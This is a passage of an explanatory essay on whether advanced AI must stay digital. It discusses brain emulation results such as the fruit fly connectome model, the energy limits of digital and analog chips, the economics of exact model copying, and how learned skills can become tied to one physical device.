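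*A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex. Without the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond strongly only when a chemical signal reaches an already active part of the cell, one layer was enough. Cao is therefore right that a neuron does much more than the simple sum that represents it in today's AI, but an ordinary digital network still reproduced the behaviour. However, the network was imitating a detailed computer model of a neuron, so the result doesn't show whether a network could reproduce details that the model lacked.

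Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue against scale separation in a 2026 paper on what they call biological computationalism. The paper is about consciousness, but its premises also bear on ability. Brains mix discrete spikes with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Events in molecules, cells and whole regions affect one another at the same time, and a limited energy supply constrains all of it. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that a brain has no separate program to extract, because the algorithm and the matter are the same thing.

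The brain's continuous signals are not much of an obstacle. Piccinini also argues that neural signals are not digital, which is a good reason to doubt that brains run digital programs. But a digital computer can still approximate a continuous process, and the error only has to fall below the brain's own noise. Updating a simulated voltage every 0.1 milliseconds instead of every millisecond takes ten times as much computation, and even the simplest methods cut the error about tenfold.

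The claim about interacting scales is more serious. If the scales in a brain interact as they do in a turbulent fluid, emulating one could take an impractical amount of computation. But even if small and large scales affect each other, that does not by itself rule out a useful summary of the small-scale activity. Weather forecasters represent clouds too small to simulate individually by their average effects, and their forecasts are still good for several days. Brains also seem to tolerate a lot of molecular change. Cells replace most of the proteins at a synapse within weeks, while some memories last for decades.

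### Does thinking need a metabolism?

In "Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism" (2022), Paul Thagard argues that thinking is not independent of its material. He reasons that all real information processing uses energy, and that a system's material determines how much energy it needs and how it gets that energy.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion could mean either that thinking takes more energy in some materials than in others, or that some materials cannot support thinking at all. The premises support only the first reading. A bicycle and a lorry use very different amounts of energy, yet either can take a parcel to the next town. A higher energy requirement makes thinking impossible only when the energy supply is limited. An animal whose brain used as much power as a house would starve, whereas a data centre can buy more electricity. Thagard's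 argument is a good reply to the view that the material makes no practical difference.

In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston build on Hinton's idea of knowledge that is lost when its hardware fails. A living thing survives only while it keeps its temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits. On their account, perceiving, learning and acting all help it do this, and intelligence is part of the same process. Software that can be moved to other hardware has no body to maintain, so it lacks intelligence of this kind.

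The argument depends mostly on its definition of intelligence, which includes self-maintenance. Someone who accepts this definition can say that a chess program has no intelligence, but the program will play just as well. Experiments could test another version of the claim, that systems with a body to protect learn more flexibly than systems without one. If this is true, engineers could give a robot a battery to charge and parts that wear out, and control it with ordinary software.

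The body seems to matter a great deal to how animals behave. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* describes a map of the fly's nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that challenges the idea of centralised control. Much of the coordination appears to come from local circuits that link nerves and body. An emulation of the brain alone could miss this coordination, so it would probably also need a simulated body.

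### What a simulated fly brain got right

The fruit fly offers the best test so far of how much detail a brain model needs. Researchers cut a fly's brain into very thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the neurons from slice to slice. The resulting connectome, or wiring diagram, records how many synapses connect each pair of neurons.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this diagram into a simulation of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple rule. Its voltage v rises with its input g and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value:

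dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T.

Here v_rest is −52 millivolts and T is 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Each spike that arrives from an excitatory neuron raises g by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection, and each spike from an inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. This change fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Because the voltage responds slowly, one excitatory synapse raises it by only about 0.04 millivolts at the peak, so about 160 of them must be active at once to make a resting neuron fire.

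The 0.275 was the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would produce a strong response in a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This motor neuron fired in all 100 runs, as expected given that fitting. But when they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depended on the real wiring.

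They then compared the simulation with living flies, using light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watching whether the proboscis moved. The simulation had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them caused it. It had predicted no movement for the other 95, but four of those caused it too. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. Predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87 per cent, so the overall figure makes the simulation look better than it is, but finding 10 of the 14 active types with only one false positive is impressive.

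Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent if this large experiment is excluded. Some of the predictions were new to biologists. For example, earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The simulation predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

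The simulation left out direct electrical links between neurons, cell shapes, internal states such as hunger, and neuropeptides (signalling molecules that can act over long distances). Some of its mistakes appear to come from these simplifications. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea had no role in feeding, and a further experiment suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides. It also missed an inhibitory type called Phantom, probably because simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect.

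These results support scale separation for simple reflexes, since a model at roughly level 4 was usually right. The known failures involve chemistry and background activity, which modellers could add. Learning is a much harder test, and the simulation did not include it. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that wiring determines much of what a fly's brain does, while the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. A wiring diagram also omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse.

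### Has anyone emulated a whole animal?

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. According to Carboncopies, a brain-emulation group, the company's chief executive then seemed to confirm that it had uploaded a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that many neuroscientists objected and that some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

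Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to an existing virtual body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but the team used only a few and chose by hand how each would affect movement. These neurons steered walking controllers already trained to imitate real flies. Vision had little effect on behaviour, and learning was largely missing. Eon says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

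Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how little such a video can prove. They connected a simulated fly body to the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons and no legs. They randomly mixed the signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Only the added network learned, and Brunton and colleagues note that randomly connected neurons could have replaced the worm's.

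A better test of an emulation is to silence or stimulate particular neurons and check that the effects match those in the animal, as Shiu and colleagues did. By that standard, even the worm has not been fully emulated, although biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that measured signals between 23,433 pairs of worm neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, because chemicals also carry messages outside the synapses.

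Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings covered about 50 per cent for the worm and 80 per cent for young zebrafish, and were usually too slow to catch individual spikes. It was still unclear which biological details an emulation needs. The largest synapse-level map of human brain tissue covered about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

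Tracing a neuron has become much cheaper, falling from about $16,500 in the original worm project to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Computing power is a smaller problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse neuron takes up 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI chips they use for comparison, and large AI companies already have more than that. (Moving signals between the chips fast enough would be harder.)

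Data is therefore the main obstacle, and collecting it takes years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will gather over five years. The project's feasibility is in doubt, and a model that learned to predict brain activity might not reproduce the mechanisms behind it.

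### Could some details be impossible to copy?

All the obstacles so far are practical, but quantum mechanics sets a limit that no technology can remove. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in state 0, state 1 or a combination of the two. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine's effect on a combination has to be the same combination of its effects on the parts:

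(0 + 1)/√2 → (00 + 11)/√2.

Two genuine copies would instead be

(0 + 1)/√2 × (0 + 1)/√2 = (00 + 01 + 10 + 11)/2.

These are different states. Measuring both qubits would always give matching results in the first state, but only half the time in the second. So no machine can copy every possible qubit, a result physicists call the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the original doesn't help, because a measurement gives only a 0 or 1 and disturbs the combination. The theorem doesn't rule out copying ordinary files, because each bit is in one of two clearly distinct states, which the machine above copies perfectly.

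In "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine" (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether everything relevant to thought in a brain could be copied. It could if the brain has what he calls a "clean digital abstraction layer", a set of large-scale features that hold everything relevant to thought and that quantum events affect only as random noise. Without such a layer, uncopyable details could influence what a person does. For instance, a microscopic event might help to open an ion channel, which might tip a neuron into firing. Nobody could then make an exact copy of the person, or even work out reliable odds for every choice. Aaronson presents this possibility as speculative and does not claim that brains are quantum computers.

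Several kinds of evidence could decide the matter:

- Engineers might scan people without harming them and build a machine that states the odds of their choices. If the choices it rated at 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time, and so on for other odds and all sorts of choices, the uncopied details would be acting as mere noise.
- Neuroscientists could measure how often microscopic events in ion channels change whether a neuron fires, and how often that changes behaviour.
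- Once a small animal has a good emulation, researchers could replace its finest details with random numbers that have the same statistics. If it still learned and behaved as well, those details would not matter to its abilities. Repeating this at coarser levels would also test scale separation.

Even if the brain depends on details that can't be copied, as Aaronson suggests it might, this would mainly be an obstacle to copying particular people. Suppose these details determine one decision in a thousand. A copy that used random numbers instead would sometimes order tea when the original would have ordered coffee, but there is no reason to expect it to be worse at mathematics. It would be less capable only if the missing details stored useful knowledge or did useful calculations, and nobody has found evidence that they do.

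### Moving a brain and matching one

It is quite plausible that the brain's own process would be hard to move to another material, at least for the foreseeable future. Cao's argument and the missing chemistry in the worm and fly models both support this. The claim that no other process could match the brain's abilities is much harder to defend, because it would require showing that every possible way of doing what people do needs something like living tissue.

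Existing machines are already evidence against the stronger claim in many areas. Chess programs beat every human without imitating a brain. The digital sphinx walks like a fly without any of a fly's neurons, which makes it a good example here but useless as a model of a fly.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could learn to write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. This is a serious failure in a copy of the diarist, but it may not matter in a system that only needs to write well.

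The same example suggests the best defence of the stronger claim. A system that imitates what people produce, without the process behind it, may fail in unfamiliar situations that people can handle. Perhaps only something very like a brain can learn so much from so little experience. But this is a claim about how well different learning methods work, and it becomes less likely with each new kind of problem that digital systems learn to handle.

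Only the stronger claim would limit superintelligence. If the weaker one is true, Hanson's firm could never run a copy of its accountant's brain for $2 an hour, but it could still run a program that does the accounts.

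## Why might advanced AI give up digital computing?

The main reason would be to save energy. One of the newest AI chips draws about as much power as 90 human brains, and some of that power is used to keep every symbol exact, which a neural network may not need. If less exact machines could do the same work with much less energy, companies might give up the ability to copy software exactly.

Advanced AI might switch to analog computing because of the physical limits of digital hardware. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* argues that digital computers are about to reach limits on density, speed and power consumption. Switching would not let an AI solve new problems, since the paper explains that analog and digital computers can solve the same ones once the theory allows for noise. How close digital computers are to the power limit depends on what they use energy for.

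### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that losing information in this way has to release heat. The minimum, now called Landauer's limit, is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

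The data sheet for NVIDIA's Rubin chip lists a speed of 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and one of its comparisons assumes a power of 1,800 watts. Each operation therefore takes

1,800 ÷ (35 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules,

or 51 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). That is about 18 million times Landauer's limit. For a complete data centre, NVIDIA gives 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second from 100 megawatts, which works out at 71 femtojoules each. Both figures assume that the chips run at full speed, so the real cost is higher.

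The comparison with Landauer's limit is a little unfair, because one operation involves many bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that even a very efficient CMOS chip (the standard kind of digital chip) would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If each switch erases one bit, Rubin uses between 6,000 and 600,000 times the minimum energy.

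### Where the rest goes

Some of the excess energy protects against noise. Heat makes electrons jitter, occasionally enough to turn a 0 into a 1. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that separates the two states. Suppose a chip makes 10²⁰ switches a second. If E is 40 times kT, noise causes about 400 errors a second. If E is 60 times kT, it causes about one error every two weeks. A switch this reliable therefore needs nearly 90 times Landauer's limit, while an analog device that can tolerate errors needs less.

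Restoring exact values also takes energy. At each step, a digital circuit pulls every signal to a full 1 or a full 0 by charging and discharging wires, and current chips lose most of the stored energy as heat. Each change loses ½CV², where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Using Ho and colleagues' figures of 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, a one-millimetre wire loses about 49 femtojoules. So sending one bit one millimetre takes about as much energy as a 4-bit operation on Rubin.

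Moving data over longer distances takes much more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that sending a bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, and fetching one from main memory about 5,000. Fetching a 4-bit weight would then take as much energy as some 400 operations, which is another reason to serve users in batches. The problem is getting worse because transistors become more efficient as they shrink but wires do not (Shalf, 2025, *Codesign for Energy Efficient Computing*).

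Digital computing adds overhead because it has to protect against noise and restore exact values, but the overhead of moving data comes from keeping memory and processor separate.

### Is the brain more efficient?

Advocates of analog computing often point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, as *The 80-Year Bet* (Rao and Bornstein, 2025) does. Rao runs a start-up that is building analog AI chips, and Bornstein works for the investment firm that published the discussion. Watts measure only how fast a machine uses energy. Comparing the brain's efficiency with a computer's also requires measuring how much work each does, and nobody knows how to count the brain's operations.

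One way to compare the brain's efficiency with Rubin's is to count signals arriving at synapses. If each of the brain's hundred trillion connections carries one signal a second on average, the brain handles 10¹⁴ signals a second and uses 200 femtojoules on each. If each signal counts as one operation, Rubin is four times as efficient as the brain. But a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1,000 digital operations, the brain uses only 0.2 femtojoules per operation and is about 250 times as efficient as Rubin. Neither one operation per signal nor 1,000 is an unreasonable assumption.

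Comparing the energy used for whole tasks avoids this problem. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write a good answer, so the brain has no obvious energy advantage on short writing tasks. Agents that work for hours use far more energy than chatbots, though they also do more.

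A brain seems to need far less energy to learn than a digital model does, but exact copying lets many digital models share the energy used in one training run. A human brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Ostrovsky says that training a leading model takes around 10²⁶ operations, which would need at least 4,000 megawatt-hours on NVIDIA's newest systems with 8-bit numbers. That is more than 1,000 times as much as the brain uses. If the developer makes a million copies of the model, however, each copy's share is 4 kilowatt-hours, or about a thousandth of the brain's total. An analog machine would lose this saving because it could not be copied exactly.

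### What precision costs an analog machine

An analog circuit can add two numbers by joining two wires, because the currents add where the wires meet. A digital circuit needs dozens of transistors for the same sum. It also needs a wire for each bit of a number, while the analog circuit represents the entire number on one wire.

The disadvantage is that the single wire has to be very quiet. To represent one more bit, it must distinguish twice as many levels in the same range of voltages, so the noise has to halve. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, explains what this costs when heat is the main source of noise. The noise on a capacitor is proportional to √(kT/C), so halving it takes four times the capacitance. Storing the same voltage on four times the capacitance takes four times the energy. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore multiplies the cost by

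4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256.

The work a digital multiplier does grows much more slowly as numbers get longer. It works like long multiplication, combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Two 4-bit numbers need 16 of these small products and two 8-bit numbers need 64, so doubling the number of bits takes about four times the work, compared with roughly twice the work for addition.

At some precision, analog and digital multipliers must use the same amount of energy. Suppose this happens at 6 bits. By these rules, the analog multiplier uses about a seventh as much energy as the digital one at 4 bits and nine times as much at 8. Murmann's more detailed estimate is similar, in that it is hard to make analog circuits competitive above 6 or 7 bits.

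The precision at which digital computing starts to use less energy than analog depends on the task and the material. *Analog synthetic biology* (Sarpeshkar, 2014) calculates it for a yeast cell that adds two numbers by making proteins. The analog method needs only two genes and uses less energy than the digital method up to nearly 10 bits of precision. At that precision, either method would take almost all the energy the cell has.

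The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had compared the two kinds of computing more generally. *Analog Versus Digital* (Sarpeshkar, 1998) concluded that the most efficient machine mixes the two and spreads its information over many wires of moderate precision. The later paper mentions an experimental chip that adds 16-bit numbers using four connected analog units, each precise to only 4 bits. Such a machine can do most of its arithmetic efficiently and restore its signals where errors would otherwise build up.

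A machine that mixes digital and analog computing can keep its software separable from its hardware, unlike a purely analog machine. In several of the designs that Murmann reviews, ordinary digital memory cells hold the weights, and only the addition is analog. Noise would affect the answers slightly, but an engineer could still copy every weight exactly to another chip.

### Why neural networks suit imprecise machines

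For most of the history of computing, engineers chose digital hardware because precise analog hardware was too expensive. A payroll program accurate to 4 bits can distinguish salaries only to the nearest sixteenth of the largest one. Neural networks tolerate imprecision much better because they add up thousands of products at a time, and random errors partly cancel. If 1,000 similar products each have an independent error of 5 per cent, their total has a typical error of only about 0.16 per cent. Engineers can also add noise during training so that the network learns weights that work despite it.

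In 2021 Murmann reported that trained neural networks could run on numbers of 4 bits or fewer, but that training usually needed at least 8. NVIDIA now lists a speed for 4-bit training too. Much of AI's arithmetic has therefore moved to precisions low enough that analog circuits should use less energy than digital ones.

Murmann estimated that an analog array could multiply two 4-bit numbers and add the result to a total using 3.8 femtojoules, about 27 times less than the roughly 103 femtojoules the Rubin chip uses for the same two operations. The figures are not directly comparable, because Murmann's covers only the array and Rubin's covers the whole chip. Digital arithmetic alone can use less than 10 femtojoules at low precision, so most of Rubin's energy must go to other work, such as moving data and controlling the calculation, which an analog chip would also have to do.

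An analog chip has to convert its results back into digital numbers whenever it stores them or sends them far. Murmann found that each conversion has to serve at least a few hundred multiplications to be worthwhile, and networks with small or unusual layers don't always allow this. One analog design's efficiency figure was about 4.5 times lower once its makers counted the energy used to fetch data from outside the array. Murmann concluded that even a five- to tenfold advantage over good digital chips would be hard to achieve in a complete system.

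### How digital chips could catch up

The tolerance for low precision that makes analog circuits attractive has already reduced the energy digital chips use per operation. By NVIDIA's figures, Rubin uses 450 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, 103 for an 8-bit one and 51 for a 4-bit one, a nearly ninefold reduction from 16 bits to 4.

Conventional chips also have room to improve. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the best possible efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation. That is some 240 times better than Rubin, although the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five either way. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware has been getting about 40 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate a 240-fold improvement would take 16 years, so digital chips will probably still be getting more efficient if superintelligence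 arrives within a decade.

Engineers can save more energy by putting memory next to the processor. Slides from Stanford list about 10 picojoules for reading the small memory nearest a processor core, against 1,300 to 2,600 for main memory on a separate chip. But there is little room for memory that close to the processor. Hashrate Index reports that the Groq 3 chip, which NVIDIA sells alongside Rubin, has about 500 megabytes of on-chip memory. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights fills 500 gigabytes, so it would need about 1,000 of these chips. Hardwired chips like the HC1 go further by building the weights into the circuits, and they are still digital.

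A more radical possibility is reversible computing. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the output is 0, any of three possible inputs could have produced it, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate avoids this by passing both inputs through unchanged and flipping a third bit if they are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again restores the third bit to its original value.

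A reversible computer could do a long calculation, copy the answer onto blank memory, and then run the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its starting state instead of erasing it. Its circuits would also have to recover the energy stored in their wires, which requires charging the wires slowly. A wire that can charge in about 10 picoseconds loses roughly 50 times less energy if the circuit takes 1,000 picoseconds to charge it.

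A reversible computer would still use 0s and 1s, so people could copy its programs exactly. The laws of physics therefore allow a computer to save energy and stay digital. But a chip that runs 100 times more slowly does a hundredth of the work in the same time, so its owner has to buy more chips to make up for it. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate, partly because they would require substantial changes to devices.

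### How much would an energy saving be worth?

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the annual cost of a typical American data centre with a gigawatt of computing equipment at $8.5 billion. Electricity, at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7 per cent. An analog machine that used no electricity would therefore save its owner at most 7 per cent, unless it was also cheaper to build or cool.

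Against this, the owner has to set the cost of losing exact copying. A digital machine can load a new model in minutes. An analog machine has to learn the model's skills by distillation, and earns nothing while it does so. The following calculation assumes that:

- an analog machine has the same price and speed as a digital one;
- it differs only in using less electricity and in having to learn each model separately;
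- a new model comes out every six months (183 days), and every machine has to switch to it.

Let e be electricity's share of the digital machine's cost, s the factor by which analog cuts its use, and f the share of time the analog machine spends learning. Compared with the digital machine, it costs 1 − e + e/s and does 1 − f as much useful work. The two are equally good value when

f = e × (1 − 1/s).

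If e is 7 per cent and the saving is tenfold, f is 6.3 per cent, or about 12 days for each model. The table shows this limit for other values.

| Electricity's share of cost | Energy use halved | Tenfold saving | Hundredfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6 days | 12 days | 13 days |
| 30% | 27 days | 49 days | 54 days |
| 60% | 55 days | 99 days | 109 days |

Beyond a tenfold saving, better efficiency hardly changes the result. What matters much more is how large electricity's share was to begin with.

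To break even, the machine would have to learn from a teacher within twelve days. If it were as fast as a rack of 72 Rubin chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of full speed, it would need more than six years to do the 10²⁶ operations that train a leading model. Learning from a teacher would therefore have to take about 1/200 of the computation of the original training. A teacher would probably reduce the computation, since it can provide better examples than the internet does, but a 200-fold reduction is a lot to ask. The target would be easier to reach for a small model that stays in use for years.

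The calculation overstates the savings from analog computing in one respect. Ostrovsky reports that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the chips, so a tenfold cut in the chips' power use would not cut the data centre's total tenfold.

Electricity's share of the total cost could grow if chips became much cheaper while electricity did not. theCUBE Research calls the 7 per cent figure a trap, partly because the high price of GPUs makes other costs look small. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, only slightly faster than energy efficiency. If both trends continued and electricity prices stayed the same, electricity would take about 40 years to reach half the total cost.

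The result changes if companies cannot get more power at any price. An owner with a fixed supply could replace one machine with ten efficient ones, and would get more work done if each spent less than 90 per cent of its time learning. That raises the limit to 165 days for each model, so learning would have to take only about 14 times less computation than the original training. The owner would still have to pay for ten times as many machines. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, called energy capacity an important problem for the American grid. Ostrovsky thinks companies able to afford the chips will probably find the power. Batteries limit power more strictly, so phones and robots may have more reason than data centres to use analog chips.

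A mixed analog-digital chip that keeps its weights in digital memory can load each new model just as a digital chip can, so even a small energy saving is worth having if the chip costs no more. Princeton Engineering's *The next AI frontier?* describes a chip by Naveen Verma that calculates inside its memory cells with analog signals and could be ten times as energy-efficient as today's best chips. If companies can get most of the energy saving from mixed designs, they have little reason to give up exact copying to get the rest.

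Cheaper manufacturing would be a better reason to switch than lower energy use. Servers make up about 60 per cent of the annual cost in Epoch AI's model, so analog servers at half the price would save 30 per cent, more than four times the entire electricity bill. Each machine could then spend 55 days learning every new model, and the switch would still break even. Hinton's suggestion that machines might learn to use imprecise, low-power parts is therefore more promising if those parts are also very cheap to make.

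## How do machines work when what they learn is tied to one device?

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The circuit distinguished two tones, but it relied on physical details of the chip that no designer had intended to use.

### A circuit that evolved on one chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user can change by loading a new file. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, of which he used a 10-by-10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of these 100 cells did and which neighbours it took signals from.

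The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A cycle lasts 1 millisecond at the lower frequency and 0.1 milliseconds at the higher. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, at least 20,000 times shorter than the shorter cycle, and Thompson provided no clock or other timing component. Many people thought the task was impossible.

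The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the tones, and scored the string by how much the average output differed between them. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by combining strings, with a preference for high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. At five seconds a test, 5,000 generations took

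50 × 5,000 × 5 = 1.25 million seconds,

or about two weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best one looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether performance dropped. The circuit needed only 32 of them. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of these constant badly damaged performance. Thompson suspected that neighbouring cells were influencing each other through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. In later tests, neither a simulation of the circuit nor a version built from separate chips worked.

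Thompson also loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different part of the chip, and the score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked perfectly across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it made mistakes at 43.0 °C, when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5 °C, when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

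The 1,800 bits are a digital file that anyone can copy exactly. Copying the file did not reproduce the behaviour, because the behaviour also depended on delays and couplings in the silicon that the file did not record.

The effect also appeared on other chips. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone circuit evolved on modern hardware. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, found an even stronger dependence on the device. They loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips of the same model, where it ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent. They then evolved an oscillator on one chip and copied it to three others. Two of these gave no measurable output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. The evolved oscillator seems to have depended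 on differences between chips that the hand-designed one tolerated.

Thompson planned to prevent this by testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not score well by suiting only one chip. If that works, whether a skill is tied to one device depends partly on how people train it.

### Multiplying with conductances

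Analog in-memory computing, a leading approach to running neural networks on analog chips, uses physics in a much more orderly way. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. The input arrives as a voltage. By Ohm's law,

current = conductance × voltage,

so the cell multiplies the input by the weight. Many cells share an output wire, where their currents add up. (A negative weight needs two cells, and the chip subtracts one current from the other.) An array with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving a single weight.

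Suppose a network has two weights, stored as conductances of 30 and 20 microsiemens, and its inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The currents are 6 and 2 microamps, which add up to an output of 8 microamps.

Real cells rarely end up at exactly the conductance an engineer targets. Suppose that on chip A the first cell is 1 too high and the second 2 too low, while on chip B the first is 2 too low and the second 1 too high.

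| Chip | Requested settings | Actual conductances | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chip | 30 and 20 | 30 and 20 | 8.0 |
| Chip A | 30 and 20 | 31 and 18 | 8.0 |
| Chip B | 30 and 20 | 28 and 21 | 7.7 |
| Chip B after more training | 30 and 23 | 28 and 24 | 8.0 |
| Chip A with chip B's new settings | 30 and 23 | 31 and 21 | 8.3 |

Chip A's errors happen to cancel for this input, though they would not for most others. Chip B's output is too low, and further training there might correct it by raising the second setting to 23. But copying the new settings to chip A would change its output to 8.3, which is worse than before. Knowledge has become tied to a device because the learned settings now correct for errors that only chip B has.

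In this case the engineer can easily measure the conductances on chip B and adjust the cells on chip A until they match. Nobody could do that with Thompson's circuit, because nobody knew which of the chip's physical properties to measure.

### Drift and conversion

*AnalogNets* (2021) describes an early attempt to move weights from a file to analog cells. The researchers trained small networks digitally, including one that recognised spoken keywords, then tested them in a simulator and on a real phase-change memory chip. Programming these cells introduces errors, and their conductance fluctuates slightly whenever the chip uses them.

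Phase-change cells also lose conductance over time. Engineers usually describe this drift with the formula

G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ and ν sets how fast it falls. If ν is 0.05, a cell loses about 30 per cent of its conductance between one minute and one day after programming. The chip could easily compensate for this if every cell drifted equally, by scaling up the output. But suppose that ν is 0.04 for the first cell in the earlier example and 0.06 for the second. After a day, the currents have fallen from 6 and 2 microamps to about 4.5 and 1.3, and scaling up the total gives 8.3 instead of 8.

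An owner who has the weights in a file can reload them whenever drift becomes a problem. If a device's conductances are the only record of what it has learned, drift gradually destroys that record.

Most designs convert each output current into a digital number before the next step, and this loses precision as well. A 4-bit weight multiplied by a 4-bit input can give as much as 15 × 15 = 225, so a column of 256 cells can total as much as 57,600. An 8-bit converter has only 256 levels to cover that range, so the levels are 225 apart, the size of the largest single product. Converters with more levels need more space and energy. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of physical neural networks, notes that conversion and digital processing account for most of the energy used in some systems that process sensor signals.

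### Learning without an exact model of the device

Backpropagation computes each correction from exact values, which an analog device doesn't provide. One solution is to train a digital model of the device, called a digital twin, and then transfer the weights to the device. Fischer and colleagues explain that the results may not transfer well if the twin leaves out some of the device's noise or other quirks, and that engineers typically have to calibrate the twin to each device.

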